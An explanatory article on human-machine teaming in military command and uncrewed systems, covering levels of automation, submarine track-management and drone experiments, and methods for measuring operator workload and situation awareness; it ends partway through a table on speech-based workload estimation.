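# Human-machine teaming in military command, control and uncrewed systems

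## What human-machine teaming means in military work

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and automated systems share a task and adjust to each other. In armed forces, the machine may be software that helps a submarine's crew work out where other ships are, or an uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or underwater vehicle that is steered remotely or acts by itself. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, as much as to robotics, because a vehicle that drives well is of little use to an operator who has lost track of where it is.

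### Command and control

Soldiers run "command" and "control" together, often as "C2", but the words mean different things. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, which lists five elements of command. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. The doctrine defines control more narrowly, as authority over "part of the activities of subordinate organisations", together with responsibility for implementing orders. In short, command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force is to achieve, and control is directing and monitoring how the force carries out that decision.

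Suppose a wounded soldier needs surgery and the only transport is an uncrewed ground vehicle. Command is deciding to send the soldier now, on that vehicle, and judging that the risk is worth taking. Control is picking the route, setting the speed and correcting the vehicle when it drifts. Machines already do much of the work of control, but it is much less clear that they could do any of the work of command.

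### Three ways of working with one vehicle

The casualty vehicle comes from a fictional scenario that Hepworth and colleagues wrote to illustrate their argument. It is a useful example because a crew could work with the same machine in quite different ways.

The simplest form is remote control, in which a soldier drives the vehicle with a hand controller while watching its camera feed. This takes up most of one person's attention and needs an unbroken radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Hepworth and colleagues describe remote control as still the predominant military use of uncrewed systems.

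Under supervisory control, the soldier sets goals for the automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of steering. Here that would mean marking the field hospital and a route on a map, letting the software drive, and stopping the vehicle if it heads for a ditch. This frees the soldier to do other work, perhaps with a second vehicle, but someone still has to notice the ditch. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, warn that people are poor monitors of routine processes, and that automation tends to fail in the complicated situations where someone who has only been watching is least ready to take over.

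In teaming, the human and the machine also adjust to each other. In the scenario, the commander tells the vehicle by voice what the trip is for and what matters most. The software computes three routes, one fast and exposed, one partly under trees, and one slow and well hidden, and displays the estimated travel time, chance of detection and chance of breakdown for each. The commander chooses the route partly under trees, ranks concealment above speed, and sets a limit on detours. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must send a message with a recommendation. Armies that give human subordinates a purpose and limits like these call it mission command, and Hepworth and colleagues call its extension to machines "meaningful human command".

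These arrangements are not sharply divided, and a single trip could involve all of them. Engineers grade the differences on scales of automation. Frizell and Weir also distinguish automation from autonomy, terms that brochures treat as synonyms. They use "automation" for a machine carrying out a defined process as programmed, and "autonomy" for one that adapts to changing surroundings and handles a complete task. A vehicle that follows a marked route is automated, while one that works out its own way around a fallen tree is at least partway to autonomy.

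### Where the work happens

In a submarine control room, the crew's machine partner is software and consoles rather than a vehicle. The crew builds a tactical picture, which is its current estimate of where every contact is, what it is and where it is heading. A contact is any vessel or other object that the sensors have detected. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, Pond and colleagues, 2019) reports Australian defence research that used a control room simulator. In that simulator, two sonar operators detect and classify contacts. An optronics operator, who works the periscope's sensors, also classifies them and estimates their range and course. Two more operators do target motion analysis, working out a contact's range, course and speed largely from how its bearing changes over time. A track manager sets priorities and checks the quality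 of the result. *Optimising the design and functionality of submarine control rooms* (Roberts, Stanton and Parnell, 2019) describes a British simulator, modelled on the Royal Navy's Astute class, that also has stations for a sonar controller, an operations officer, ship control and the officer of the watch. In the dived tracking operations described in *Go Deeper, Go Deeper* (2018), the crew covertly follows one priority contact while keeping track of all the others for the boat's own safety.

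A station that supervises several vehicles may be far from all of them. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (2025), from the US Navy engineering centre NIWC Atlantic, reports a test in which the US Sixth Fleet in Italy controlled uncrewed boats in Portugal. The aim was for one operator to manage aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together. According to Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, such an operator has to know what each vessel is doing, how it is interacting with its surroundings, and how to take it over at any moment. More data does not always help, and can overwhelm the operator. The US Department of War wants to go further with its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software programme meant to let one person direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle on any maker's platform (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances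 Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

In a land unit, robot operators ride close behind their machines over rough ground, within reach of enemy fire, and one of them may be wounded partway through a task. In US Army exercises in 2024, a cavalry platoon ran four robotic combat vehicles from two crewed control vehicles (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). The Army had designed the robots as remotely controlled scouts and escorts that could also act as decoys. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested how uncrewed systems could help troops breach obstacles (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*).

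### Why forces want it

The obvious purpose of the Fort Bragg test was to keep soldiers away from the hazards of a breach. Lacdan gives the US Army's slogan for this idea as "no blood for first contact", meaning that when two forces meet, a robot should take the risk that a soldier normally would. Frizell and Weir make a similar case for warships. They treat a smaller crew as a goal in its own right because it leaves fewer people aboard a ship that an enemy may hit, and they are unsure whether saving money is a main driver.

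Roberts and colleagues expect better sonar and new underwater vehicles to send submarine control rooms more data, and more complex data, while navies keep crews the same size or shrink them. Crews or machines would then have to handle the extra work. Promoters of multi-vehicle stations openly cite staffing as a benefit. An engineer on the Portuguese test told NIWC Atlantic that one operator commanding several kinds of vehicle extends the Navy's reach "without expanding our personnel requirements".

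These aims can conflict. In October 2024, according to Lacdan, the US Army still needed two soldiers for one robot in some cases. Such a robot saves no manpower, though it may well save lives. Where one operator does replace several, the saving depends on how much that operator can attend to.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. When it is too high, people fixate on one thing, adapt slowly and make mistakes. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR*, a 2025 paper on measuring mental load from signals such as brain activity and heartbeat, links low workload to boredom, drowsiness and lapses of attention. Automation that removes most of an operator's work may therefore make that person less able to catch an error. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it during the task. They also time people's responses to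 a signal in a second, minor task, taking slow responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995 as perception, comprehension and projection. A sonar operator who hears a new contact has perceived it. Recognising it as a trawler is comprehension, and working out that it will cross ahead of the submarine in ten minutes is projection. A mistake at one level carries into the next. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, suggests that this happened when the Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in 2018, and that the bridge team had probably settled on a wrong account of the situation and then looked for information that fitted it. Researchers measure situation awareness by questioning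 people about the situation while they work and checking their answers.

Researchers disagree about where situation awareness resides. Frizell and Weir hold that it exists only in the operator's mind. Roberts and colleagues treat it as spread across the people and equipment in the control room, so that no one person has all of it. Josten adds that crew members' knowledge must be compatible but need not be identical. Testing them individually can therefore miss problems in the crew as a whole, even when individual scores are good. Josten cites the USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a merchant ship in 2017 after poor communication between its bridge and its combat information centre.

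### The dispute over the word "team"

People in the field disagree about whether a machine that takes part in the work is a member of the team. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the debate.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the leading opponent of the word "teammate". He wants designers to build powerful, predictable tools for which human users "can take responsibility". He argues that calling machines teammates plays down what is special about people, above all their responsibility, and tempts designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do better. Another critic, Sarkar, observes that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, which a designed commercial product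 does not have. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a related policy concern, that human-like wording can blur responsibility by suggesting that systems act independently of the people and institutions that build and deploy them.

Defenders of the word reply that the critics wrongly assume a teammate must be like a human one. In 2007, Groom and Nass required a teammate to share mental models, put the group's needs before its own and trust the others, and concluded that machines failed. Later writers require only that the machine make decisions or act within some domain, cope with novel problems and coordinate with others. Many point to dogs, which have worked with people in hunting, search and bomb detection without being humanlike. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) states that teaming need not imply equal responsibility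 or authority, and that a human should stay in charge. Hepworth and colleagues, who hold that military machines are moving "from tools to teammates", concede that mutual trust does not carry over. The casualty vehicle, for example, cannot trust the commander, even if the commander has confidence in it.

The two camps are closer on responsibility than their vocabulary suggests. In Hepworth and colleagues' scenario, the commander delegates some decisions to the casualty vehicle, along with authority and responsibility for carrying out the trip within set limits. The commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission, and people remain accountable. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) illustrates the legal position with an example from the US Navy. A captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides still loses her command, and handing the execution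 of a task to a machine does not change that responsibility. Even so, Filler worries that commanders may start to treat a machine's output as moral cover for decisions that remain theirs.

The remaining disagreement is about how the word affects the people who use it, and there is little evidence on this. McCarthy notes that people attribute minds to machines with little or no prompting, so banning the word would not stop them. The best-known stories come from bomb-disposal troops. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats one about a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to fetch a disabled robot. Nobody can tell from this anecdote whether calling the robot a tool would have kept the soldier behind cover.

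A third group would drop both words and study "joint activity", testing the people and machines together. One advantage is that this produces numbers. McCarthy cites a 2019 experiment in which chemists working alone were right about 66% of the time, the machine alone about 72%, and the machine guided by the chemists' intuition about 76%. He also admits that such measured gains are rare, and predicting chemistry is very different from combat. McCarthy adopts the joint-activity group's methods but keeps the word "teammate".

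Wood proposes another role for the person, modelled on the handler of a combat dog. Handlers would help train the machine, try to trick it to learn where it fails, refuse to release it when the risk to civilians is too great, and answer for what it does. Wood recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because one software fault can spread across a whole network of vehicles in a way that a dog's mistake would not. A more practical difficulty is that a handler's judgement comes from long familiarity with a particular animal, while the Pentagon's programme is built around one operator directing a mixed fleet of cheap, expendable drones.

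## Dividing tasks between operator and machine

Remote control, supervisory control and teaming are loose labels for how much of a job the machine does. Researchers need a finer scale to compare arrangements, and many still start from a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles.

### Ten levels of automation

The list runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. The middle column below paraphrases the version in Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), *Teammates Instead of Tools*, and the last column describes what is left for the person to do.

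| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides whether to follow it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects in time | Watches the clock, and objects if necessary |
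| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Checks afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Waits to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a bigger change than the numbering suggests. Up to level 5, the machine acts only if the operator agrees, whereas from level 6 upwards it acts unless the operator objects. Suppose software classifies a new contact as a trawler while the operator is busy. At level 5 the contact stays unidentified until the operator comes back to it, but at level 6 it appears as a trawler on everyone's display.

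### Four stages of a task

The list treats a job as one decision, which is an obvious weakness. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by splitting a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can work at a high level in one stage and a low level in another. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that the "degree of automation" rises when the machine takes over more of a stage or moves into later stages.

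Tracking and classifying a contact involves all four. An unaided operator has to spot a faint trace on a sonar display, decide whether it is a vessel or noise, and keep recording its bearing. If software flags the trace and logs the bearings, the operator checks the flagged traces and, at least in principle, keeps looking for vessels the software missed. This work can be dull. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes a similar job, in which operators search for threats in sonar images of the seabed that uncrewed vehicles have collected. They often go through a whole dataset without encountering a threat.

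Analysis here means target motion analysis on those bearings, then finding the closest point of approach, which is where and when the contact will pass nearest to the submarine. A slow ship nearby and a fast ship far away can produce the same bearings. Software can do the arithmetic and draw the most likely track, but the operator still has to judge whether the result is believable, such as whether a supposed merchant ship is really making 40 knots.

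The next stage is to identify the contact. The software would propose "trawler", and the operator would compare that with the contact's behaviour, such as whether it has been going back and forth over a fishing ground.

Acting is usually a routine matter of entering the classification in the tactical picture and marking the closest point of approach. If the software does this too, the operator only has to check finished entries for mistakes. This stage also includes actions such as diving to avoid an approaching ship, where a mistake can't be undone with a mouse click.

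Gladman's article on the design of future submarines, *You can't just add autonomy*, reports that autonomy is already moving into control and combat functions, where it is "filtering data, generating predictions and influencing decisions". These tasks span the first three stages, from gathering information to choosing an action. According to Rebensky and colleagues, Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted less for choosing and carrying out actions when a mistake could have serious consequences.

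### The predicted trade-off

Their caution fits a prediction found in most of this research. A higher degree of automation is expected to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to leave the operator less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found the effect in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments.

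The supposed mechanism is that an operator has less reason to look at contacts when software classifies them. Classifying by hand makes her look at each one, and she remembers some of what she sees. If the software goes wrong, she must notice the fault, rebuild her knowledge of the situation and take up a task she has not been doing, probably in a hurry. Researchers call taking the task back "return to manual control". Onnasch and colleagues expected the damage to appear mainly when automation moves from helping with analysis to choosing and acting.

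Griffiths and colleagues compared automation on either side of that boundary. They had 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia do a simulated air traffic control job. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other, and the student worked out which would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Everyone first practised for 30 minutes without automation, then did three 30-minute sessions containing 30 conflicts. In both groups, the software missed the same six conflicts without any warning.

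Students whose software resolved conflicts by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the rules required five miles of separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught. The higher degree of automation was also expected to reduce workload, but the reduction was slight and not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of slower recovery better than it supports the other predictions.

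A ship simulator study found similar problems with awareness. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had Chinese and European helmsmen take a coastal trading vessel along routes in the Baltic and questioned them about the situation along the way. Steering by autopilot and high workload each reduced situation awareness, and the effects were additive, so the autopilot reduced awareness about as much in busy conditions as in quiet ones.

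Professional experience may not help operators much when automation fails. In simulator studies with 50 and 60 participants, Chan (2024), in *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, found that seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing automation faults. An operator ashore would probably have even more difficulty. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that someone supervising an uncrewed ship lacks the physical cues available on board and so depends more on the technology.

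### Submarine track management

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have also tested the prediction on the submarine task itself. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group paid the university A$82,087 for a 2016–17 project on automation for the track manager, according to UWA's *Automated track motion analysis to aid the submarine Track Manager*.

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control...* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with university students, who each worked alone at a simulated track management station under lighter and heavier task loads. The software gathered and analysed information but made no decisions, which puts it on the supposedly safe side of Onnasch's boundary. Some students had no automation, some had it continuously, some could switch it on and off themselves, and some had software that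 switched on and off as the task load changed.

Continuous automation improved performance and lowered workload. When students controlled the switching themselves, performance improved more moderately and workload also fell. Switching according to task load improved neither. All of these arrangements reduced situation awareness, even though the students still made every decision. The students also did worse on a task that the software did not support but that required mental processing similar to the tasks it did support.

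Automation never led to a significant deficit in the students' performance when they returned to manual control. According to the lumberjack account, loss of awareness makes recovery difficult, yet the students lost awareness and recovered adequately. Perhaps they could pick up what they had missed by looking at the display again, or the effect may have been too small for these experiments to detect.

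Tatasciore and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, tested automation on the risky side of the boundary. Students again watched the position and heading of contacts to classify them, marked each one's closest point of approach, and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second had software that recommended actions, and a third had software that carried them out. Late in the task the automation failed, either recommending or making a wrong classification.

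Software that recommended actions lowered workload and improved performance on the tasks it covered, but worsened performance on the tasks it did not cover. Software that acted by itself also lowered workload, and performance on the tasks it covered was perfect until the failure because the machine was doing them. Compared with students who had no automation, the students using this software showed no loss of situation awareness, did no worse on the remaining work and were no worse at returning to manual control, contrary to the prediction that they would be the worst affected.

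They were less likely to notice the failure than students who received recommendations, and immediately afterwards they classified contacts less accurately than students who had worked without help throughout.

Together with Chen's results, this is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the boundary. Software that only informed people reduced their awareness, while software that acted for them did not. One likely reason is that reading a recommendation and comparing it with the display takes a student's attention, whereas a completed action requires none and leaves time to look around. However, the results come from separate experiments, and the software differed in more than its degree of automation.

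The results also suggest that "coping with failure" covers two abilities, detecting the failure and doing the task by hand, which researchers should measure separately. Tatasciore and colleagues did so and found that only detection suffered. The 12.1-second delay in the air traffic experiment included the time it took to notice that the software had missed something, which could account for much of the delay.

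Leaving the operator a small duty may help with this. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying task in which, in one condition, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots in that condition responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than under manual control. The paper therefore recommends, on performance grounds alone, that pilots keep the final say over weapons.

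### Four levels with four aircraft

Rebensky and colleagues tested a similar division of work with several uncrewed aircraft. Participants averaged 24 years old, and more than half had never flown a drone. Each person watched the camera views of four simulated aircraft searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes, then picked a route free of enemies. The aircraft flew themselves and photographed the soldiers they detected. The four conditions differed only in how each soldier was labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and every participant completed all four in five-minute missions.

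| Condition (level) | How a target got its label | Correct targets | Workload score | Distress score | Wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (1) | The person chose it | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice (4) | The software suggested one, the person chose | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent (5) | The software pre-selected one, the person confirmed | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
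| Veto (7) | The software filed it, the person could change it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

Accuracy, workload and distress were all significantly better with consent and veto than with manual and advice. There was no significant difference between consent and veto, or between manual and advice. Advice helped very little. One participant said "it still feels like manual", because the person still had to examine every picture.

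Consent and veto differed in how participants handled the software's mistakes. In each mission the aircraft missed two of 26 targets and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two of those they found. In the veto condition, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the missed targets. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent is the best compromise. This is plausible, but they give no significance test for the corrections or the choice of route, and a difference of one or two wrong routes could easily be due to chance.

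In the veto condition, a participant who did nothing would have scored about 85%, because the software alone would have got 22 of the 26 targets right. Assuming that the researchers counted all 26, a score of 88.5% means that the participant added roughly one correct target per mission.

The results also call for caution because the analysis excludes eight of the 49 people who finished the experiment. Six were left out because their trust ratings or their tendency to take extra photographs were far from the average. These six may have relied on the software most or least, and their behaviour matters to anyone choosing between consent and veto.

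### When the vehicle asks for help

In all these experiments the operator had to discover the machine's mistakes. With a take-over request, the machine instead stops and prompts the operator to decide or to steer. Andersson and Othman (2026) studied such requests from an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying supplies in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Six of their 33 participants had some military background, which could be as little as basic training.

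Participants watched videos from the vehicle's camera, with a smaller view from an uncrewed aircraft flying about ten seconds ahead. The vehicle stopped at each possible obstacle, either a parked truck or a stack of logs. On one mission it then drove on by itself, and the participant could not intervene. On the other it sent a take-over request, and the participant chose between letting it continue and taking manual control.

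In the cases that Andersson and Othman analysed, the ground camera always showed a clear path. The aerial picture also showed a clear path in half of the cases. In the other half, it showed the truck or the logs blocking the way, as if the scene had changed since the aircraft passed.

People felt more responsible for the mission with requests than when they could only watch, rating their responsibility 3.9 and 2.9 respectively on a seven-point scale. Requests did not add to mental workload, which averaged 6.3 with them and 6.5 without on a 20-point scale. Participants took control 7.6% of the time when the two pictures agreed and 31.8% of the time when they conflicted. Decisions did not take significantly longer when the pictures conflicted.

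Since the path was clear, all those take-overs were unnecessary, at least in hindsight. The experiment included some real obstacles, but only for variety, and the analysis excludes them. The figures therefore measure how often an outdated picture prompts needless intervention, not how often people would stop a vehicle that was about to hit something.

Participants did not drive either. The video ended when they chose to take over, so the experiment measured the decision to return to manual control but not how hard it was to do so. Andersson and Othman conclude that take-over requests, together with an aerial view that displays how old its image is, give the best conditions for situation awareness. They asked about awareness only once, after both missions, so the ratings cannot be used to compare the two.

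Andersson and Othman's more modest findings about the aerial view are easier to accept. Almost all participants wanted to keep it, mainly to plan ahead, although they rated the reliability of its information at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the ground vehicle's. Several were unsure how old the picture on the screen was. Two thought the aircraft was following the vehicle, although the briefing had said the opposite. Andersson and Othman propose displaying the time difference between the two views, which would be easy to do.

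Take-over requests work only if the machine detects that it is in difficulty, and better displays will not remove this limit. In the air traffic experiment the software missed six conflicts, and in the submarine experiment it filed a wrong classification as if it were correct, so neither failure would have produced a request. Setting the machine to issue requests more readily would catch some of these cases, but it would also produce more false alarms, which Andersson and Othman warn can seriously undermine such a system.

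### Do fixed levels describe real work?

Critics have objected to choosing a level of automation and designing to it. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) traces the fixed division of tasks to the time-and-motion methods of early manufacturing, and argues that its shortcomings have become clearer as systems have grown more complex. *What to Automate* (2013) blames many of automation's limitations on designers who set its type and level permanently. An aircraft's autopilot is a familiar exception, because the pilot can change how much it does at any time. *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* argues that the traditional scales give little direct guidance on how to divide supervisory work.

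The experiments give these critics considerable support. In the study with four aircraft, moving from level 1 to level 4 produced no measurable improvement, nor did moving from level 5 to level 7. All of the improvement came between levels 4 and 5, where the practical difference was a menu with the answer already filled in. Rebensky and colleagues add that the wording also changed. In the advice condition the software "thinks" a target is hostile, while in the consent condition it has "marked" the target as hostile, which might have made people doubt the advice more. If details like these can outweigh three steps on the scale, a navy cannot learn much from a level number about how a console will perform.

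A single number for the level of automation also leaves out the operator's other duties. In both submarine studies, automating some tasks could make students worse at another. A designer who measured performance only on the automated tasks would have missed this, and on a real boat the neglected task might be the one that prevents a collision. Levels also change during a mission. The ground vehicle in the Chalmers thesis drove itself until it stopped, and then handed the decision to a person.

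Flexible automation does not necessarily work better. Chen and colleagues tried two flexible versions, and both reduced situation awareness, as continuous automation did, but with a smaller benefit or none. Switching by task load is a crude method, and software could respond to the operator's state instead. Still, the fixed level of automation does not seem to have been the only problem in these experiments. The scale remains useful for establishing what happens if the operator does nothing, which any crew should know about its equipment.

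Researchers also disagree about whether to use intermediate levels of automation at all. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes them as a way to keep operators involved, so that they stay aware and recover better from failures. *To automate or not to automate* argues instead for a "cliff-edge" principle, under which complex, safety-critical work should not be automated until the automation can take over the task completely.

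Under the cliff-edge principle, a submarine crew would classify contacts by hand until software could do it without supervision. Nobody would have to watch the software for rare mistakes, but the crew would give up, perhaps for many years, the reductions in workload that both submarine studies measured. People would also have to spend a long time checking the software before a navy could decide that it no longer needed supervision.

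## Measuring workload and adjusting automation to it

Software that adjusts its share of the work to the operator needs an estimate of how busy the operator is. Researchers also need this estimate to compare one arrangement with another, and they rely on a few instruments that measure rather different things. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) points out that test programmes commonly require a new system to maintain or improve situation awareness but have no standard way of measuring it.

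### Ratings and reaction times

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After finishing a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the work went, each out of 100. The average is the workload score. The questionnaire doesn't interrupt the task, but it also doesn't record how workload changed during it. An operator who was idle for 25 minutes and overloaded for five has to describe both periods with one set of ratings. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* raises this objection for people who monitor screens, whose workload can vary with the amount of information displayed.

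The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) prompts operators at intervals during a task to give a single rating of their current workload by pressing a number, which gives researchers a curve over time. Michailovs and colleagues used it with novice and expert crews in their submarine control room simulator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used a similar rating with pilots in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report. A light and a tone came on every 30 seconds, and the pilot had ten seconds to move a slider to a number from 1 to 10. This interrupts the pilot about 20 times in a ten-minute session. A missing answer is also hard to interpret, because the pilot may have been too busy to respond or may not have been paying attention.

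In a detection response task, a small light, tone or vibration comes on every few seconds, and the operator presses a button as quickly as possible. Average reaction time and the number of missed signals both rise as the operator's spare capacity shrinks. The method does not rely on people's opinions of their own workload, but pressing the button is extra work, and some operators will neglect one task to protect the other. A slow reaction also does not show which part of the job is causing the load.

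### Probing situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests operators on facts about their situation. The researcher freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions. A submariner might have to mark where a trawler is, judge whether it is getting closer and estimate when it will cross ahead. The score is the share of correct answers. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight simulator study, participants turned away from the instruments to answer 38 questions spread over six freezes. Freezing isn't possible on a submarine at sea, but it can work even in a large staff exercise. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes an exercise that stopped twice a day while the staff took a quiz on their screens.

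The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator accepts a question when ready, and the researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. A quick correct answer means the operator either knew the fact or knew where to look for it. But a busy operator can put off the question until things calm down, so SPAM may miss the moments when awareness is worst.

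Both methods need questions that are relevant to the particular job. For *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013) analysed submariners' goals with expert submariners and based their questions on that analysis. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use because it asks people how aware they felt, but such ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and people who have just done well tend to rate themselves highly.

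This criticism comes from *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. SAGAT disturbs operators less because it freezes the whole simulation, so they lose nothing while they answer. With SPAM, the contacts keep moving. Some of the reviews disagree and describe SAGAT as intrusive.

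Loft, Bowden and colleagues (2015), in *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management*, compared SAGAT and SPAM on a simulated submarine task. Participants followed contacts on a tactical display and a sonar display. During each scenario they answered either SAGAT or SPAM questions and gave ATWIT ratings, and afterwards they filled in NASA-TLX and SART. SAGAT scores predicted performance beyond what the ratings could predict on all three of the participants' tasks, while SPAM scores did so on only some of them. SAGAT slightly increased reported workload but did not harm performance, and SPAM was not disruptive.

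The submarine result on disruption goes against the overall pattern that Moens and colleagues found. SAGAT still looks like the better choice in a simulator, but a navy that wants to measure awareness during an exercise at sea will probably have to use SPAM and accept its lower sensitivity.

### Heart rate, posture and gaze

All of these methods require the operator to do something extra, so a system that has to track workload continuously needs signals they give off anyway.

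A chest strap can record heart rate and how much the interval between beats varies. Both change with mental effort, but also with stress and physical exertion. Moens and colleagues found that short tasks end before the heart's response stabilizes. Some straps also have motion sensors that record posture. Posture data help distinguish someone carrying a load from someone sitting still, but probably reveal little about how hard a seated operator is thinking.

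Eye trackers use cameras to record where people look, how long their gaze rests there, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers with simulated aircraft. When the aircraft needed attention, the operators' pupils widened from 3.80 to 4.05 mm on average, and they blinked about half as often. Pupils also respond to light, so a brighter screen could easily hide a change this small. Vogl and colleagues dealt with this by measuring each pilot's pupils at rest in front of both versions of their display.

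Gaze is an even weaker measure of situation awareness. Moens and colleagues report that only four of the ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or one of its variants found a significant correlation. An operator can look straight at a contact without working out what it is doing. Eye trackers are also less reliable in changing light and uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

### Estimating workload from speech

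Many operators already wear a microphone, which makes the voice an attractive source of workload data. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) estimate only the demand that speaking places on a person. They intend this as one component of a broader workload estimate, with other measures covering listening and thinking.

Their algorithm works as follows:

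1. It takes the last five seconds of sound, and repeats the whole process every second.
2. It divides the sound into overlapping slices of 50 milliseconds and calculates the loudness and pitch of each.
3. It decides which slices contain a voice. A slice counts if it is loud enough compared with the background, has a pitch, and has a waveform that crosses zero about as often as a human voice does. The algorithm discards any run shorter than a tenth of a second as noise.
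4. If nobody spoke during the five seconds, the estimate is zero and the algorithm stops there.
5. Otherwise it counts peaks in loudness as syllables to get a speaking rate. It also calculates the average and spread of loudness, pitch and voice activity.
6. A neural network turns these seven numbers into one workload estimate, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 4.

The network was trained on data from two earlier experiments. In one, 30 people with an average age of 26 supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They kept it on course, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls with a set phrase. In the other, 18 people worked beside a robot on a mock search for hazardous materials. The workload values treated as correct for each moment came from IMPRINT Pro, a modelling tool that assigns a value to each activity in a task. The tool assumes that people speak when the script calls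 for it, but participants answered late, talked to themselves or missed calls.

Fortune and colleagues therefore report errors both for all of the data and for only the moments when the model and the voice detector agreed on whether the person was speaking. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average workload, and their target was less than 5%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error where model and detector agreed | Error on all data | Correlation on all data |
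|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft task, day one | Same people, day two | 49% | 279% | 0.09 |
| Aircraft task, 29 people | The one person left out, for each of the 30 | 25% | 330% | 0.08 |
| Aircraft task | Robot task | 61% | 214% | 0.04 |
| Robot task | Aircraft task | 40% | 302% | 0.07 |

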